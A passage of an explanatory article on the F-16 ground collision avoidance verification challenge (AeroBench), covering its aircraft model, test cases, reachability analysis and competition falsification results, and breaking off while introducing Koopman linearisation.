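# Stanley Bak and the F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance Verification Challenge

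## Why the challenge was proposed

The F-16 ground collision avoidance challenge is a public set of test problems for researchers who try to prove that computer-controlled machines are safe. It consists of a simulated F-16 fighter, a simple automatic recovery that pulls the aircraft out of a dive, and lists of starting conditions from which the aircraft has to stay above the ground. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018) introduced the problems in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* and released the simulation code, called AeroBench, in MATLAB and Python versions. The problems get harder in three steps, from control of the engine alone, to climbing and descending without sideways motion, to the full recovery in a model with 16 variables.

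Peter Heidlauf, Alexander Collins and Michael Bolender worked in the Aerospace Systems Directorate of the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Their co-author Stanley Bak had just left AFRL and listed Safe Sky Analytics, a research consulting company he helped run, as his affiliation on the paper. According to his Stony Brook University staff page, he was a research computer scientist at AFRL from 2013 to 2018 and joined the university in autumn 2020. He is now an associate professor of computer science there. Heidlauf and colleagues presented the problems in Oxford on 13 July 2018, at a workshop on the applied verification of continuous and hybrid systems.

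### The system on the real aircraft

In a hard, fast turn, a fighter pilot feels several times the normal force of gravity, and blood rushes away from the head. Vision fades, and the pilot may pass out. If the aircraft is turning towards the ground at that moment, it can crash even though nothing is wrong with it. A pilot who is disoriented or fixated on a target can also fly a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's product page *Auto GCAS*, citing Air Force statistics, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

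The remedy is an automatic ground collision avoidance system (GCAS), which Lockheed Martin, AFRL and NASA developed together and which entered service on Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It uses precise navigation, aircraft performance data and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it. Waiting that long keeps the system from interfering with ordinary low flying, but leaves little height to spare in the recovery. Lockheed Martin describes one case in which a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

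Heidlauf and colleagues reported that, by the start of 2018, the system was confirmed to have saved six aircraft, worth at least $25 million each, and seven lives. Lockheed Martin now counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, while *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory summary, gives 11 and 12. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2 December 2026), a Russian-language report on Israel's purchase of the system, still gave the higher figures, qualified by "at least", and attributed them to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm. The true number may be higher, because parts of Lockheed Martin's page date from 2019 or 2020.

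This system inspired Heidlauf and colleagues, but they used none of its contents. They state in a footnote to their paper that the academic code and recovery logic are "in no way connected to the code or methodology" of the real one, and Heidlauf repeated the disclaimer in *AeroBenchVV*, the web page for the MATLAB version. Both systems recover by rolling the wings level and then pulling up at 5 g, but AeroBench has no terrain map, only flat ground at altitude zero. They left the question of how late a recovery can safely begin as an extra problem for others. A crash in AeroBench is therefore not evidence of a fault in the real system, and a proof about AeroBench would not certify the real system.

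### What a proof has to cover

In one example dive, an F-16 is at 3,600 feet, flying at 540 feet per second, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon and its wings banked at 45 degrees. Many of the paper's hardest cases start at or near this position. The aircraft is losing more than 500 feet of height per second and is about seven seconds from the ground. After a short delay, the automatic recovery rolls the wings level, then pulls up until the nose is above the horizon.

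A simulation computes a single flight from one exact starting state, so its result applies only to that flight. The program moves the aircraft forward in small time steps and checks at each step that the altitude is still at least zero.

Formal verification means proving that a model meets a stated requirement for every allowed starting state and input. Let X be the set of allowed starting states, and let alt(t, x) be the altitude t seconds after starting from x. The requirement is that alt(t, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X and every t up to the end of the manoeuvre. Proving this for every x is hard because X is normally a continuous range.

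Suppose the dive may begin anywhere between 3,600 and 3,700 feet, with the wings at any bank from level to 45 degrees. A thousand simulations spread evenly over both ranges would test a start about every three feet and every degree and a half. Even if all of them ended safely, infinitely many starts in between would remain untested. These gaps matter because the recovery changes its behaviour once the wings test as level, so two nearly identical dives can make that change at different moments and then diverge. In a very smooth system, the gaps might not matter much, since neighbouring starts would lead to similar flights.

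The gaps between samples become a far worse problem with more variables. Testing every combination of the highest and lowest values of 16 variables takes 65,536 runs. Testing ten values of each would take 10 million billion runs, or roughly 300,000 years at a thousand runs a second. The published cases hold many of the variables constant, which leaves fewer combinations to test, but there are always untested values between the samples.

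Sampling can become part of a proof if another argument covers the cases between the samples. Suppose an engineer could show that moving the starting altitude by one foot never changes the lowest point of the flight by more than two feet. Runs spaced ten feet apart would then cover a range of altitudes. Every start in the range would lie within five feet of a tested one, so its lowest point would lie within ten feet of a tested lowest point. If all the tested flights cleared the ground by more than ten feet, all the others would clear it too. The hard part is proving the two-foot limit. Heidlauf and colleagues wrote that even for the engine, their easiest problem, sampling alone probably cannot guarantee that no violation exists "without further reasoning", because the model is nonlinear.

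Flight tests of the real system have a similar limit. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, reports that AFRL's programme recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. This is strong evidence, but even if each fly-up were an independent random sample of the conditions pilots meet in service, the record would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as one in 560.

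Falsification makes better use of simulations by searching for a failure. A program simulates one dive, records how close the aircraft came to the ground, and picks the next starting conditions to try to bring it closer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2020 review, describes work on an F-16 controller as a search for violations of a minimum altitude from various initial conditions. One crash is enough to show that the requirement is false for the model. If the search finds no crash, the requirement could still be false, though a long and clever search may reasonably raise an engineer's confidence.

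Reachability analysis follows all possible dives together rather than one at a time. It computes a set containing every state the aircraft could be in after the first fraction of a second, then after the next, and so on. If no part of any set lies below the ground, then no flight does either, including those nobody simulated. The computed sets usually have to be somewhat too large, since an exact answer is rarely available, and the excess can build up. A set may then dip below the ground even though every real trajectory of the model stays above it, which makes the analysis inconclusive.

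The recovery is also a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches between modes. Speed, height and attitude change continuously, while the logic switches from waiting to rolling to pulling. Heidlauf specified that AeroBench is hybrid in a limited sense, because the equations of motion can change abruptly but the state does not jump. In the usual textbook model of a bouncing ball, by contrast, the velocity does jump. Switches still complicate reachability analysis, because some of the dives in the set may have reached wings-level while others are still rolling, and the tool has to track both groups.

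Bak had been thinking about this aircraft for at least a year before the paper. In the talk slides *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) named the real GCAS as an inspiration. They described the F-16 as "very well-studied", but listed its drawbacks as about 15 variables, nonlinear equations, discrete switches and look-up tables. In *Predictable Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a later talk at the University of Maryland, Bak (2020) called it "unsettling" that simulations cannot guarantee the absence of unsafe behaviour, because so many systems that mix software and physics are safety-critical. He added that methods which work with whole sets of states can usually handle only very small models.

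In the same talk, however, Bak reported verifying properties of linear systems with up to a billion variables. The F-16 model has only 15 or 16, so the number of variables cannot be the main obstacle. Linear equations turn a flat-sided set of states into another flat-sided set, which a computer can store exactly. Nonlinear equations, such as the F-16's, bend the set, so the tool must wrap it in a simpler shape, adding a little excess each time.

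### Point masses and Dubins paths

Researchers had verified aircraft manoeuvres before 2018. The complaint of Heidlauf and colleagues was that they had often done so on "very simplified models", which treat the aircraft as a point mass or assume that it follows a Dubins path. The second name comes from the mathematician Lester Dubins, who in 1957 studied the shortest curve between two points when the curve may not bend too sharply and must leave and arrive in given directions. As a model of a vehicle it has three variables, the positions x and y and the heading ψ:

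x′ = v cos ψ, y′ = v sin ψ, ψ′ = u, with |u| ≤ v/r

Here the prime marks a rate of change, v is a constant speed, u is the turn rate the controller chooses, and r is the radius of the tightest possible turn.

A small model is a sensible choice for some questions. When two airliners several miles apart turn to avoid each other, the outcome depends on the geometry of their tracks, and the second or two that each spends banking hardly matters. A small model also makes a complete proof much more likely.

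The dive is a different kind of problem. In its usual flat form the Dubins model has no altitude, so nobody can even write down the requirement to stay above the ground. A point mass can have an altitude, and it gives a rough estimate of the recovery. Assume that the speed stays constant, that the wings are already level and that the full 5-g pull begins at once. The height lost before the aircraft is flying level is then

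(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the pull in multiples of g, and γ is the angle of the dive. With 540 feet per second, 5 g and 72 degrees, this comes to about 1,450 feet. The aircraft began at 3,600, so the recovery appears to have some 2,150 feet in hand.

At the original rate of descent, the aircraft would use up that margin in about four seconds. Everything the estimate ignored has to fit within it. The aircraft must first roll, and it loses more than 500 feet for every second it spends rolling. The nose also takes time to rise, because the control surfaces have to start the whole airframe rotating. The aircraft is likely to gain speed in the dive, and a faster aircraft needs more height for the same 5-g pull. Whether the wings can produce 5 g at all depends on the airspeed and the angle at which they meet the air. A proof about the point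 mass would leave out these effects, which decide whether the recovery succeeds.

AeroBench puts many of these effects back by modelling the aircraft's orientation and rotation along with its position and speed. Heidlauf said he hoped this would motivate better analysis methods and move the field from Dubins-style models "towards the sorts of models used in aerospace engineering", but he conceded that "these models are still very simple" compared with those engineers use in practice. Among other improvements, the paper suggests adding models of the sensors, which measure the aircraft's state, and the actuators, which move its control surfaces. Without sensor models, the simulated controller works from perfect measurements.

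Later users have sometimes described AeroBench more generously than Heidlauf did. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, a 2022 paper on predicting during operation whether a system will break a requirement, calls it a "high-fidelity simulator". That is fair compared with a Dubins path, but Heidlauf's description is safer to rely on when applying results to a real F-16.

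## The simulated aircraft and its test problems

### Sixteen variables

The aircraft in AeroBench is based on wind-tunnel measurements that NASA published in 1979. Brian Stevens and Frank Lewis used a simplified version in their textbook *Aircraft Control and Simulation*, and Heidlauf and colleagues took the AeroBench model from that book. Pine Tree Labs' *Subsonic F-16*, a software tutorial, recommends the NASA data as a benchmark because few public descriptions of a high-performance military aircraft are as complete.

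Sixteen numbers describe the aircraft and its fast controller at any instant, and a differential equation gives the rate at which each one changes.

| Variables | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vt, α, β | Airspeed, angle of attack (the angle between the nose and the oncoming air, seen from the side) and sideslip (the same, seen from above) |
| φ, θ, ψ | Roll, pitch and yaw angles, which give the aircraft's orientation |
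| P, Q, R | Rates of rotation in roll, pitch and yaw |
| pn, pe, alt | Distance north, distance east and altitude |
| pow | Engine power, which lags behind the throttle |
| Three integrators | Running totals of the controller's errors in upward acceleration, roll rate and sideways motion |

The first 12 describe a rigid body moving freely in space, and their equations are ordinary mechanics. *Learning to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* (2021), a paper on controlling machines from very little data, writes out the equation for forward motion:

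u′ = Rv − Qw − g sin θ + F/m

Here u, v and w are the velocities along the nose, the right wing and the belly, m is the mass, and F is the thrust and aerodynamic force along the nose. The first two terms appear because the axes turn with the aircraft. The altitude requirement depends on another equation:

alt′ = u sin θ − v cos θ sin φ − w cos θ cos φ

In a steep dive the first term dominates, and the aircraft loses height at nearly its airspeed. Both equations are nonlinear because they multiply variables together or take their sines and cosines, so a set of states that starts with flat sides develops curved ones.

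### From a command to a movement

AeroBench controls the aircraft in two layers. The outer-loop controller is a finite-state machine, a set of modes with rules for switching between them. It commands the throttle, the upward acceleration, the roll rate, and the sum of sideways acceleration and yaw rate. The standard manoeuvres hold that sum at zero because pilots dislike the combination. The throttle command goes straight to the engine, and the inner-loop controller converts the other commands into angles for the elevator, ailerons and rudder, which control pitch, roll and yaw respectively.

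The aircraft could not fly for long without the inner loop. The F-16's designers made it slightly unstable so that it would manoeuvre better. Wolfram's *Static Longitudinal Stability of Fixed Wing Aircraft*, a computer demonstration, shows that no fixed elevator angle makes straight flight stable when the centre of gravity is in its reference position. The elevator has to keep moving in response to the angle of attack.

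Heidlauf and colleagues designed the inner loop with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method. They found a trim point, a steady flight condition in which the forces balance, and replaced the nonlinear equations with linear approximations that are accurate near it. The method then computes the controller gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. They designed one controller for pitching and another for rolling and yawing, since pitching hardly affects the other two motions near trim, or they it. They adjusted the weights until each controller responded at the speed F-16 pilots expect.

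The gains appear in *Adaptation of F16 model*, a University of Illinois copy of the Python code. In that copy, the elevator angle in degrees is

δe = −0.75 + 156.9(α − 0.039) + 31.0Q + 38.7I

with α in radians and Q in radians per second. I is the integrator for upward acceleration, the running total over time of actual minus commanded acceleration. The −0.75 and 0.039 are the elevator angle and angle of attack at the trim point, 502 feet per second at 1,000 feet.

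If the outer loop commands a pull of 5 g while the aircraft is flying at 1 g, the shortfall is 4 g. After a tenth of a second, I has reached about −0.4 and moved the elevator some 15 degrees in the nose-up direction. The nose rises and the angle of attack grows, so the wings produce more lift and the flight path starts to curve upwards. As α and Q increase, the second and third terms push the elevator back, which keeps the nose from rising too fast.

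According to the wind-tunnel tables, a 5-g pull at 540 feet per second and 2,000 feet requires an angle of attack of about 15 degrees. The α term alone would then push the elevator 35 degrees nose-down, past its 25-degree limit. To hold the pull, I has to settle near −1.1, and it can only get there by accumulating shortfall. The effect is equivalent to flying for roughly 0.3 seconds without any pull, which loses about 150 feet in the example dive. The point-mass formula leaves out this loss, which is estimated here from the gains and tables.

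The pull-up also takes the aircraft far from the trim point, where the angle of attack was only about 2 degrees. Engineers usually handle this with gain scheduling, computing gains at many flight conditions and blending them during flight. Heidlauf and colleagues left it out to keep the problem simple. *Learning to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* calls the controller "highly-tuned", which is true only near the trim point. At 1,000 feet per second and 10,000 feet, where several test cases begin, the air pushes on a deflected elevator about three times as hard as at the trim point, but the gains stay the same.

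### Tables, polynomials and switches

The aerodynamic forces come from measurements, and the user can choose between two ways of computing them. The Stevens version looks them up in tables. The pitching-moment table, for example, has entries for every 5 degrees of angle of attack and every 12 degrees of elevator, and the program interpolates between them. This divides the table into 44 rectangles, each with its own formula. The forces are continuous where two rectangles meet, but their slopes change abruptly. In the pull-up above, the angle of attack rises from 2 to 15 degrees and crosses grid lines at 5 and 10. When a reachability tool's set of possible states straddles a grid line, the tool has to follow flights on both sides.

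In *Global Nonlinear Parametric Modeling with Application to F-16 Aerodynamics*, Morelli offers an alternative that replaces the tables with polynomials. The procedure tried many terms and kept those that improved the fit by more than a penalty for each added term. The resulting formulas are short and have smooth derivatives of every order, which makes them much easier to bound over a set of states. In one simulated manoeuvre, at a 10-degree angle of attack, the polynomial model's response stayed within 10 percent of the table-based model's.

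The two versions still give different results. With the elevator at zero and a 15-degree angle of attack, the table gives a small nose-up moment and the polynomial a small nose-down one. Two degrees of elevator would offset the difference, so the controller can probably correct for it, but a proof for one version does not apply to the other. Both versions are also limited by the original tests, which used a 16-percent scale model below Mach 0.6, with no weapons or fuel tanks under the wings. Morelli's fit covers angles of attack from −10 to 45 degrees.

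Even with the polynomials, the model is not entirely smooth, because the code still takes thrust and damping (the air's resistance to rotation) from tables. The Illinois copy also adds the tabulated damping to polynomials that already include it, so it counts damping roughly twice. A proof about that code would apply to an aircraft that resists rotation more than either set of data implies. When comparing results, it also helps to know which release produced them, because Heidlauf warns that later MATLAB versions may be incompatible with the original.

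The engine model is less smooth than the aerodynamic model. Power runs from 0 to 100, with different rules below 50 and above it, where the afterburner engages. At full throttle, power rises at 10 units per second just before it reaches 50 and at 250 just after. Heidlauf and colleagues place this change at 70 percent throttle, while the formulas in the Illinois copy change at 77. Air temperature follows one rule up to the stratosphere and another above that altitude, which affects thrust through the speed of sound.

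The verifier receives all of this as a program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), which uses the model to test collision avoidance between several aircraft, notes that Python code computes the rates of change. A simulator can run such code directly. For a proof, someone usually has to translate its tables and if-statements into mathematics that the verification tool accepts, and then show that the translation matches the code.

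### The engine and altitude problems

In the easiest level, only airspeed and engine power vary. A proportional controller sets the throttle according to the gap between the actual and target speeds. The aircraft must come within 5 percent of the target speed in at most 60 seconds.

Case 1A starts at exactly 1,000 feet per second and an altitude of 10,000 feet, with a target speed between 1,200 and 1,220 feet per second. Case 1D lets the starting speed vary by 100 feet per second and the altitude by 1,000 feet. Case 1H allows any starting speed and any target speed between 1,000 and 2,000 feet per second, and any altitude from 5,000 to 30,000 feet. In cases 1E to 1G, the aircraft has to accelerate from 1,000 to at least 2,200 feet per second. Heidlauf and colleagues show one simulation from case 1E that meets the requirement.

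These speeds lie well outside the wind-tunnel data. At 20,000 feet, 2,200 feet per second is more than twice the speed of sound, and the thrust table ends at Mach 1, so the code extrapolates linearly from the table's last segment. The engine cases are reasonable exercises for a verification tool, but their results are weak evidence of how fast an F-16 accelerates.

The middle level has seven variables: airspeed, angle of attack, pitch angle, pitch rate, altitude, engine power and the integrator for upward acceleration. The aircraft flies straight, without rolling or yawing, while a simple controller guides it toward a target altitude. The load on the pilot must stay between −2 and 9 g. Loads outside this range can damage the airframe and require a long inspection. The range is lopsided because a strongly negative load drives blood into the pilot's brain, which people tolerate badly. For the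 same reason, F-16 pilots prefer to descend by rolling upside down and pulling back on the stick.

Cases 2A to 2H repeat the engine problems with the added motion. In case 2I, the aircraft starts between 550 and 560 feet and has to settle at 500. Cases 2J to 2L use larger altitude changes or wider ranges of speed. Cases 2M to 2P add uncertainty of about 6 degrees in angle of attack and 6 degrees per second in pitch rate. The pitch angle initially equals the angle of attack in these cases, so the flight path still starts level.

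The controller can fail this requirement because it corrects more strongly the further the aircraft is from its target. In an example from Heidlauf and colleagues, the load falls below −2 half a second into the flight. The Illinois copy records a load of zero in level flight, where a pilot feels 1 g, so entering −2 and 9 as limits in its checker would allow total loads from −1 to 10 g.

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses both levels to find out why a given flight missed its target speed or broke a safety limit.

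### Recovering from the dive

The hardest level uses all 16 variables. Its outer loop has a mode for each stage of the recovery:

1. Wait for a short delay.
2. Roll until the wings are level.
3. Pull up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon.
4. Return control to the pilot.

The main requirement is that altitude never falls below zero. Other limits check that the flight stays within the range where the model is valid.

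Unless a case specifies otherwise, the recovery begins from the example dive described earlier, at 3,600 feet with the nose 72 degrees down, an angle of attack of 2.1 degrees and engine power of 9. The aircraft descends at 540 × sin 72°, or about 514 feet per second.

For this dive, the point-mass formula gives a height loss of about 1,450 feet during the pull-up. Once the wings are level, the dive angle γ shrinks at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V, where V is the airspeed and n the total load in multiples of g, while the aircraft loses height at V sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost per unit of angle, and adding this up from 72 degrees to level flight gives the total. The pull-up leaves 2,150 feet for the delay and the roll, so at a descent rate of 514 feet per second, it has to begin within 4.2 seconds.

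This estimate did not come from the simulator, and some of its assumptions are generous. With three seconds of delay and rolling, it puts the aircraft level about 600 feet above the ground. But gravity would add as much as 92 feet per second in those three seconds, and a pull at the higher speed needs nearly 2,000 feet. Including the extra height lost while accelerating, the whole recovery would take about 3,650 feet, slightly more than is available. The assumption about the "5" may be too strict. If it is a command on the code's own scale, which starts from zero in level flight, the total load is 6 g and the original pull takes only about 1,170 feet.

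How quickly the aircraft rolls depends on the outer loop. Sayan Mitra adapted Bak's code at Illinois and included a waypoint-following autopilot, which commands a roll rate of 0.75 times the error in roll angle minus 0.5 times the current roll rate. If the aircraft followed that command perfectly, it would take 4.4 seconds to go from 45 degrees of bank to 5. That is fast enough for flying to a waypoint, but in this dive it would use up all the time before the pull.

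Cases 3A to 3P repeat the earlier problems with the full model. The rest concern the dive and vary the starting state, the position of the centre of gravity, and the coefficients that set the aerodynamic forces and moments:

| Case | Altitude (ft) | Bank | Pitch | Centre of gravity | Aerodynamic coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Q | 3,600 to 3,700 | 45° | −72° | ±5% | Standard |
| 3R | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0° to 45° | −72° | ±5% | Standard |
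| 3S | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0° to 45° | −108° to −72° | ±5% | Standard |
| 3T | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0° to 45° | −108° to −72° | ±25% | Standard |
| 3U | 3,600 | 45° | −72° | ±5% | All six ±40% |
| 3V | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0° to 45° | −72° | ±5% | All six ±40% |
| 3W | 3,600 to 3,700 | 0° to 45° | −108° to −72° | ±5% | All six ±40% |
| 3X | 3,600 | 45° | −72° | Standard | All six ±40% |
| 3Y | 3,600 | 45° | −72° | Standard | All six ±45% |
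| 3Z | 3,600 | 45° | −72° | Standard | Three moments ±55% |

Case 3S is much harder than 3R because the pull-up has to turn the aircraft through a larger angle. A pitch of −90 degrees is a vertical dive, and at −108 degrees the nose is past vertical. By the same estimate, the time before the pull-up must begin falls from 4.2 seconds to 2.9 seconds for the vertical dive and 2.0 seconds for the start at −108 degrees.

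The vertical dive also causes a mathematical problem, because the equations for the roll and yaw angles divide by the cosine of the pitch angle, which is zero at −90 degrees. A simulation will usually step over that value. A reachability tool that starts with the whole range of pitch has to divide by a range containing zero, so it can't compute a finite bound on how fast those angles change. Quaternions, which describe orientation with four numbers instead of three angles, would avoid this but would change the model.

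The variations in the aircraft itself represent different loads and errors in the data. A 5-percent shift in the centre of gravity moves it a little over two inches, and a 25-percent shift moves it about a foot. Moving it backwards makes the aircraft less stable, while the inner loop's gains stay the same. Errors in the aerodynamic coefficients matter at least as much. If the wings produce 40 percent less lift than the tables predict, a 5-g pull requires an angle of attack of about 27 degrees instead of 15.

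*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023), a paper on predicting and repairing failures, reports that the published controller cannot keep the aircraft safe across the full range of starting conditions. If that is right, the aircraft can crash in at least one of these cases, and a tool that declared them all safe would be wrong.

### The boundary of recovery

Heidlauf and colleagues also posed the challenge of finding the boundary between states from which the recovery succeeds and states from which it fails. An aircraft could then start the recovery just before it crossed that boundary.

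Let m(x) be the lowest altitude the aircraft reaches if the recovery begins in state x. The recoverable states are those with m(x) ≥ 0, and their boundary is where m(x) = 0. Over flat ground, m(x) does not depend on north position, east position or heading, so 13 of the 16 state variables matter.

If the other 12 variables stay fixed, simulation can find the lowest safe starting altitude by repeatedly halving the range. Twelve runs narrow a range of 4,096 feet to one foot. This assumes that starting higher never makes a recovery fail, which is plausible but would need a proof. Repeating the search for every combination of ten values of each of the other 12 variables would take 12 trillion runs.

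An approximate boundary could be good enough for a trigger if it erred by being too high. The trigger would then sometimes take control from a pilot who was in no danger, but a boundary that is too low causes a crash. Reachability analysis errs on the safe side because its sets are too large, but if they are much too large, the trigger will fire during ordinary low flying.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* trains a neural network to predict altitude during these recoveries based on the flight so far, then measures its prediction errors on other simulated flights. The resulting error bound holds with a chosen probability, so a trigger based on it could still act too late in a small share of dives.

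## Searching for crashes and trying to rule them out

### Turning a requirement into a score

To steer towards a crash, a falsification program needs a score for how close each flight came to crashing. If the score recorded only whether the aircraft crashed, clearing the ground by 50 feet would count the same as clearing it by 2,000.

Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time, provides the score. The F-16 requirement is

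always[0, 15] (altitude > 0)

which means that the altitude has to stay above zero for 15 seconds. Each part of an STL formula has a rule for computing its robustness, the margin by which a flight meets or breaks it. At any one moment, the robustness of "altitude > 0" is simply the altitude. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval, so the robustness of the whole formula is

ρ = min alt(t), for 0 ≤ t ≤ 15

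Each simulated flight's score is its lowest altitude in feet. A flight that descends to a minimum of 120 feet scores 120, and one that ends up 300 feet below the simulated ground scores −300.

The score is less useful when a requirement mixes units. When a formula joins two conditions with "and", its score is the smaller of their two margins. If the formula also limited the load on the pilot, a margin of 3 g would count as smaller than a margin of 400 feet, so pilot load rather than altitude would mostly guide the search. The altitude requirement doesn't have this problem because it involves only one quantity.

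On this model, a search picks a starting roll, pitch and yaw, simulates 15 seconds of the recovery, and stops if the score is zero or below. Otherwise it picks another start, and search methods differ mainly in how they pick it. Random sampling does not use the earlier scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a smooth surface to them, estimates how uncertain the surface is at each point, and next tries a start where the surface is low or very uncertain.

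### The competition's version of the dive

Most of the published searches come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition of verification tools attached to the workshop where Heidlauf and colleagues presented their challenge. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give these ranges for the F-16 problem:

| Angle | Range |
|---|---|
| Roll | 36° to 51° |
| Pitch | −72° to −63° |
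| Yaw | −67.5° to −22.5° |

Heading makes no difference over flat ground, so the outcome should depend only on roll and pitch. This problem is therefore much smaller than the original cases, some of which vary ten quantities at once.

The competition reports give neither the starting altitude nor the starting speed, so anyone repeating the problem has to take them from the shared model files. Both values strongly affect whether the aircraft crashes. By the point-mass estimate, the example dive from 3,600 feet is close to the limit for recovery, so changing the starting altitude by a few hundred feet could make nearly every start safe or nearly every start fatal.

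The ranges have not changed since 2019, although Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019) misprinted them in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* as −90 to −97.2 degrees for pitch and 45 to 67.5 degrees for yaw. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) noted the error in a footnote to *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* and explained that the earlier results had used the correct ranges.

The competition's dives also start at different pitches from those in the original cases. Apart from the level-flight problems, the original cases start with the nose 72 degrees down or steeper, so the two sets overlap only at 72 degrees. A crash from a pitch of −65 degrees shows that the competition's requirement is false, but it doesn't settle any of the original cases.

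### What the searches found

In 2026, each tool made ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. Four entries, including ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo, found a crash in every run. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser needed 123.0 simulations on average, and the other three entries needed 45.9, 147.0 and 388.5.

ATheNA lets an engineer add a hand-written hint to the automatic robustness score. For the F-16, its team studied the model and chose a hint that favours the largest possible initial roll and the lowest possible initial pitch. The search then minimised an equal mix of the hint and the robustness score. The reasoning behind the hint is sound but limited. By the point-mass formula, at the example dive's speed, a 5-g pull loses about 1,160 feet from a 63-degree dive and about 1,450 from a 72-degree dive. A larger bank also takes longer to remove.

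If that were the whole story, nobody would need a search. One simulation at 51 degrees of roll and −72 of pitch would produce the crash. The earlier results suggest that it isn't so simple:

| Report | Search | Runs that found a crash | Mean simulations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Uniform random sampling | 0 of 50 | – |
| 2019 | Breach | 1 of 50 | 297 |
| 2019 | S-TaLiRo | 7 of 50 | 127.6 |
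| 2021 | FalStar, starting from extreme values | 1 of 1 | 69 |
| 2025 | FReaK | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | Ψ-TaLiRo, Bayesian optimisation | 10 of 10 | 123.0 |
| 2026 | Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | 0 of 10 | – |

Breach begins by testing the corners of the search space, where every input is at one end of its range. It found its only crash on simulation 297, long after it should have finished the corners. FalStar also started from extreme values and needed 69 simulations to find a crash. If both tools tested the extremes of the three angles first, the steepest and most banked start probably did not lead to a crash in the model they used. This could be because the switch from rolling to pulling can make nearly identical dives diverge.

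In 2019, random sampling found no crashes in 50 runs of 300 simulations each, or 15,000 flights in total. At 95 percent confidence, this means that fewer than about one in 5,000 starting states led to a crash in that version of the problem. Guided searches could still find such a small crash region because a flight's lowest altitude usually falls gradually as its starting state gets closer to that region.

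The Bayesian optimiser's results are consistent with this. It tries 100 starts before it begins to use its fitted surface, and its median run took 125 simulations. So in at least half of the runs, the first 100 starts produced no crash, and the surface led the optimiser to one soon afterwards.

No independent check has confirmed any of these crashes. Since 2021, the organisers have rerun many of the submitted inputs with their own program, but as of 2026 the program did not support the F-16 model. Such checks are useful because, on other problems, Ernst and colleagues found a wrong input limit, a requirement with the wrong time bounds, and an incorrectly copied result. They also warned that model versions and equation solver settings can change a result. Checking an F-16 crash would take one 15-second simulation from the reported start.

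### Why Part-X found nothing

Part-X, which belongs to the same toolbox as the Bayesian optimiser, is more ambitious because it estimates what fraction of the whole search space fails, with lower and upper bounds at 95 percent confidence. To do this, it divides the space into smaller and smaller regions, fits a statistical surface in each, and classifies regions as safe or failing. For the F-16 it found no crash in ten runs, and both bounds were zero.

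Taken literally, the upper bound means that almost no starting state leads to a crash. Yet the other method in the same toolbox found a crash every time. The two results can't both be right if the methods searched the same model.

A small failing region explains part of the conflict. Part-X begins with 20 samples, fits a smooth surface to their scores, and can stop sampling a region closely once the surface is safely above zero throughout it. If crashes occupy only a thin strip, 20 or 40 samples could easily miss it, and the fitted surface would then miss it too. Part-X also assumes that the score is locally continuous, which a mode switch may violate.

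That explains the missing crashes but not an upper bound of exactly zero. Rounding doesn't explain it either, since the same results include bounds as small as 0.0027 percent. A better clue comes from a car gearbox problem, in which second gear has to stay engaged for 2.5 seconds. Part-X found violations in all ten runs but still reported zero for both bounds. Random sampling needed about 74 simulations to find a violation, so roughly 1.4 percent of the inputs fail. On a problem with five chasing cars, Part-X again found violations in all ten runs and reported bounds of zero.

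The bounds therefore seem to describe the fitted surface rather than the simulated system, at least when failures are rare. A result of zero from Part-X is weak evidence that the F-16 is safe. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse the bounds in depth.

Different model versions are another possible cause, though a less likely one because the same team ran both methods and published them in one package. This can't be ruled out without checking the actual runs.

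The case for a mismatch is stronger with FReaK. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, give its average number of simulations as 1.0, so the first counted simulation crashed in all ten runs. If only one start in 5,000 crashes, or even one in 100, that cannot be luck. Either FReaK always began from a start that happens to crash, or its setup made crashes far more common, for instance by using a lower starting altitude. Publishing the ten starts and the model settings would probably resolve the question.

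### Searching with a linear stand-in

Bak returned to falsification in 2024 with FReaK, which he published with six colleagues. It uses reachability analysis to find crashes instead of ruling them out.

The method relies on an idea named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman: a nonlinear system can become linear if one adds more variables. Take a system with two variables that change at each step as follows:

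x → ax

y → by + cx²

The x² term makes the second rule nonlinear. If we add a third variable, z = x², it changes by z → a²z, and the second rule becomes y → by + cz. All three rules are then linear, and they describe the original system exactly.

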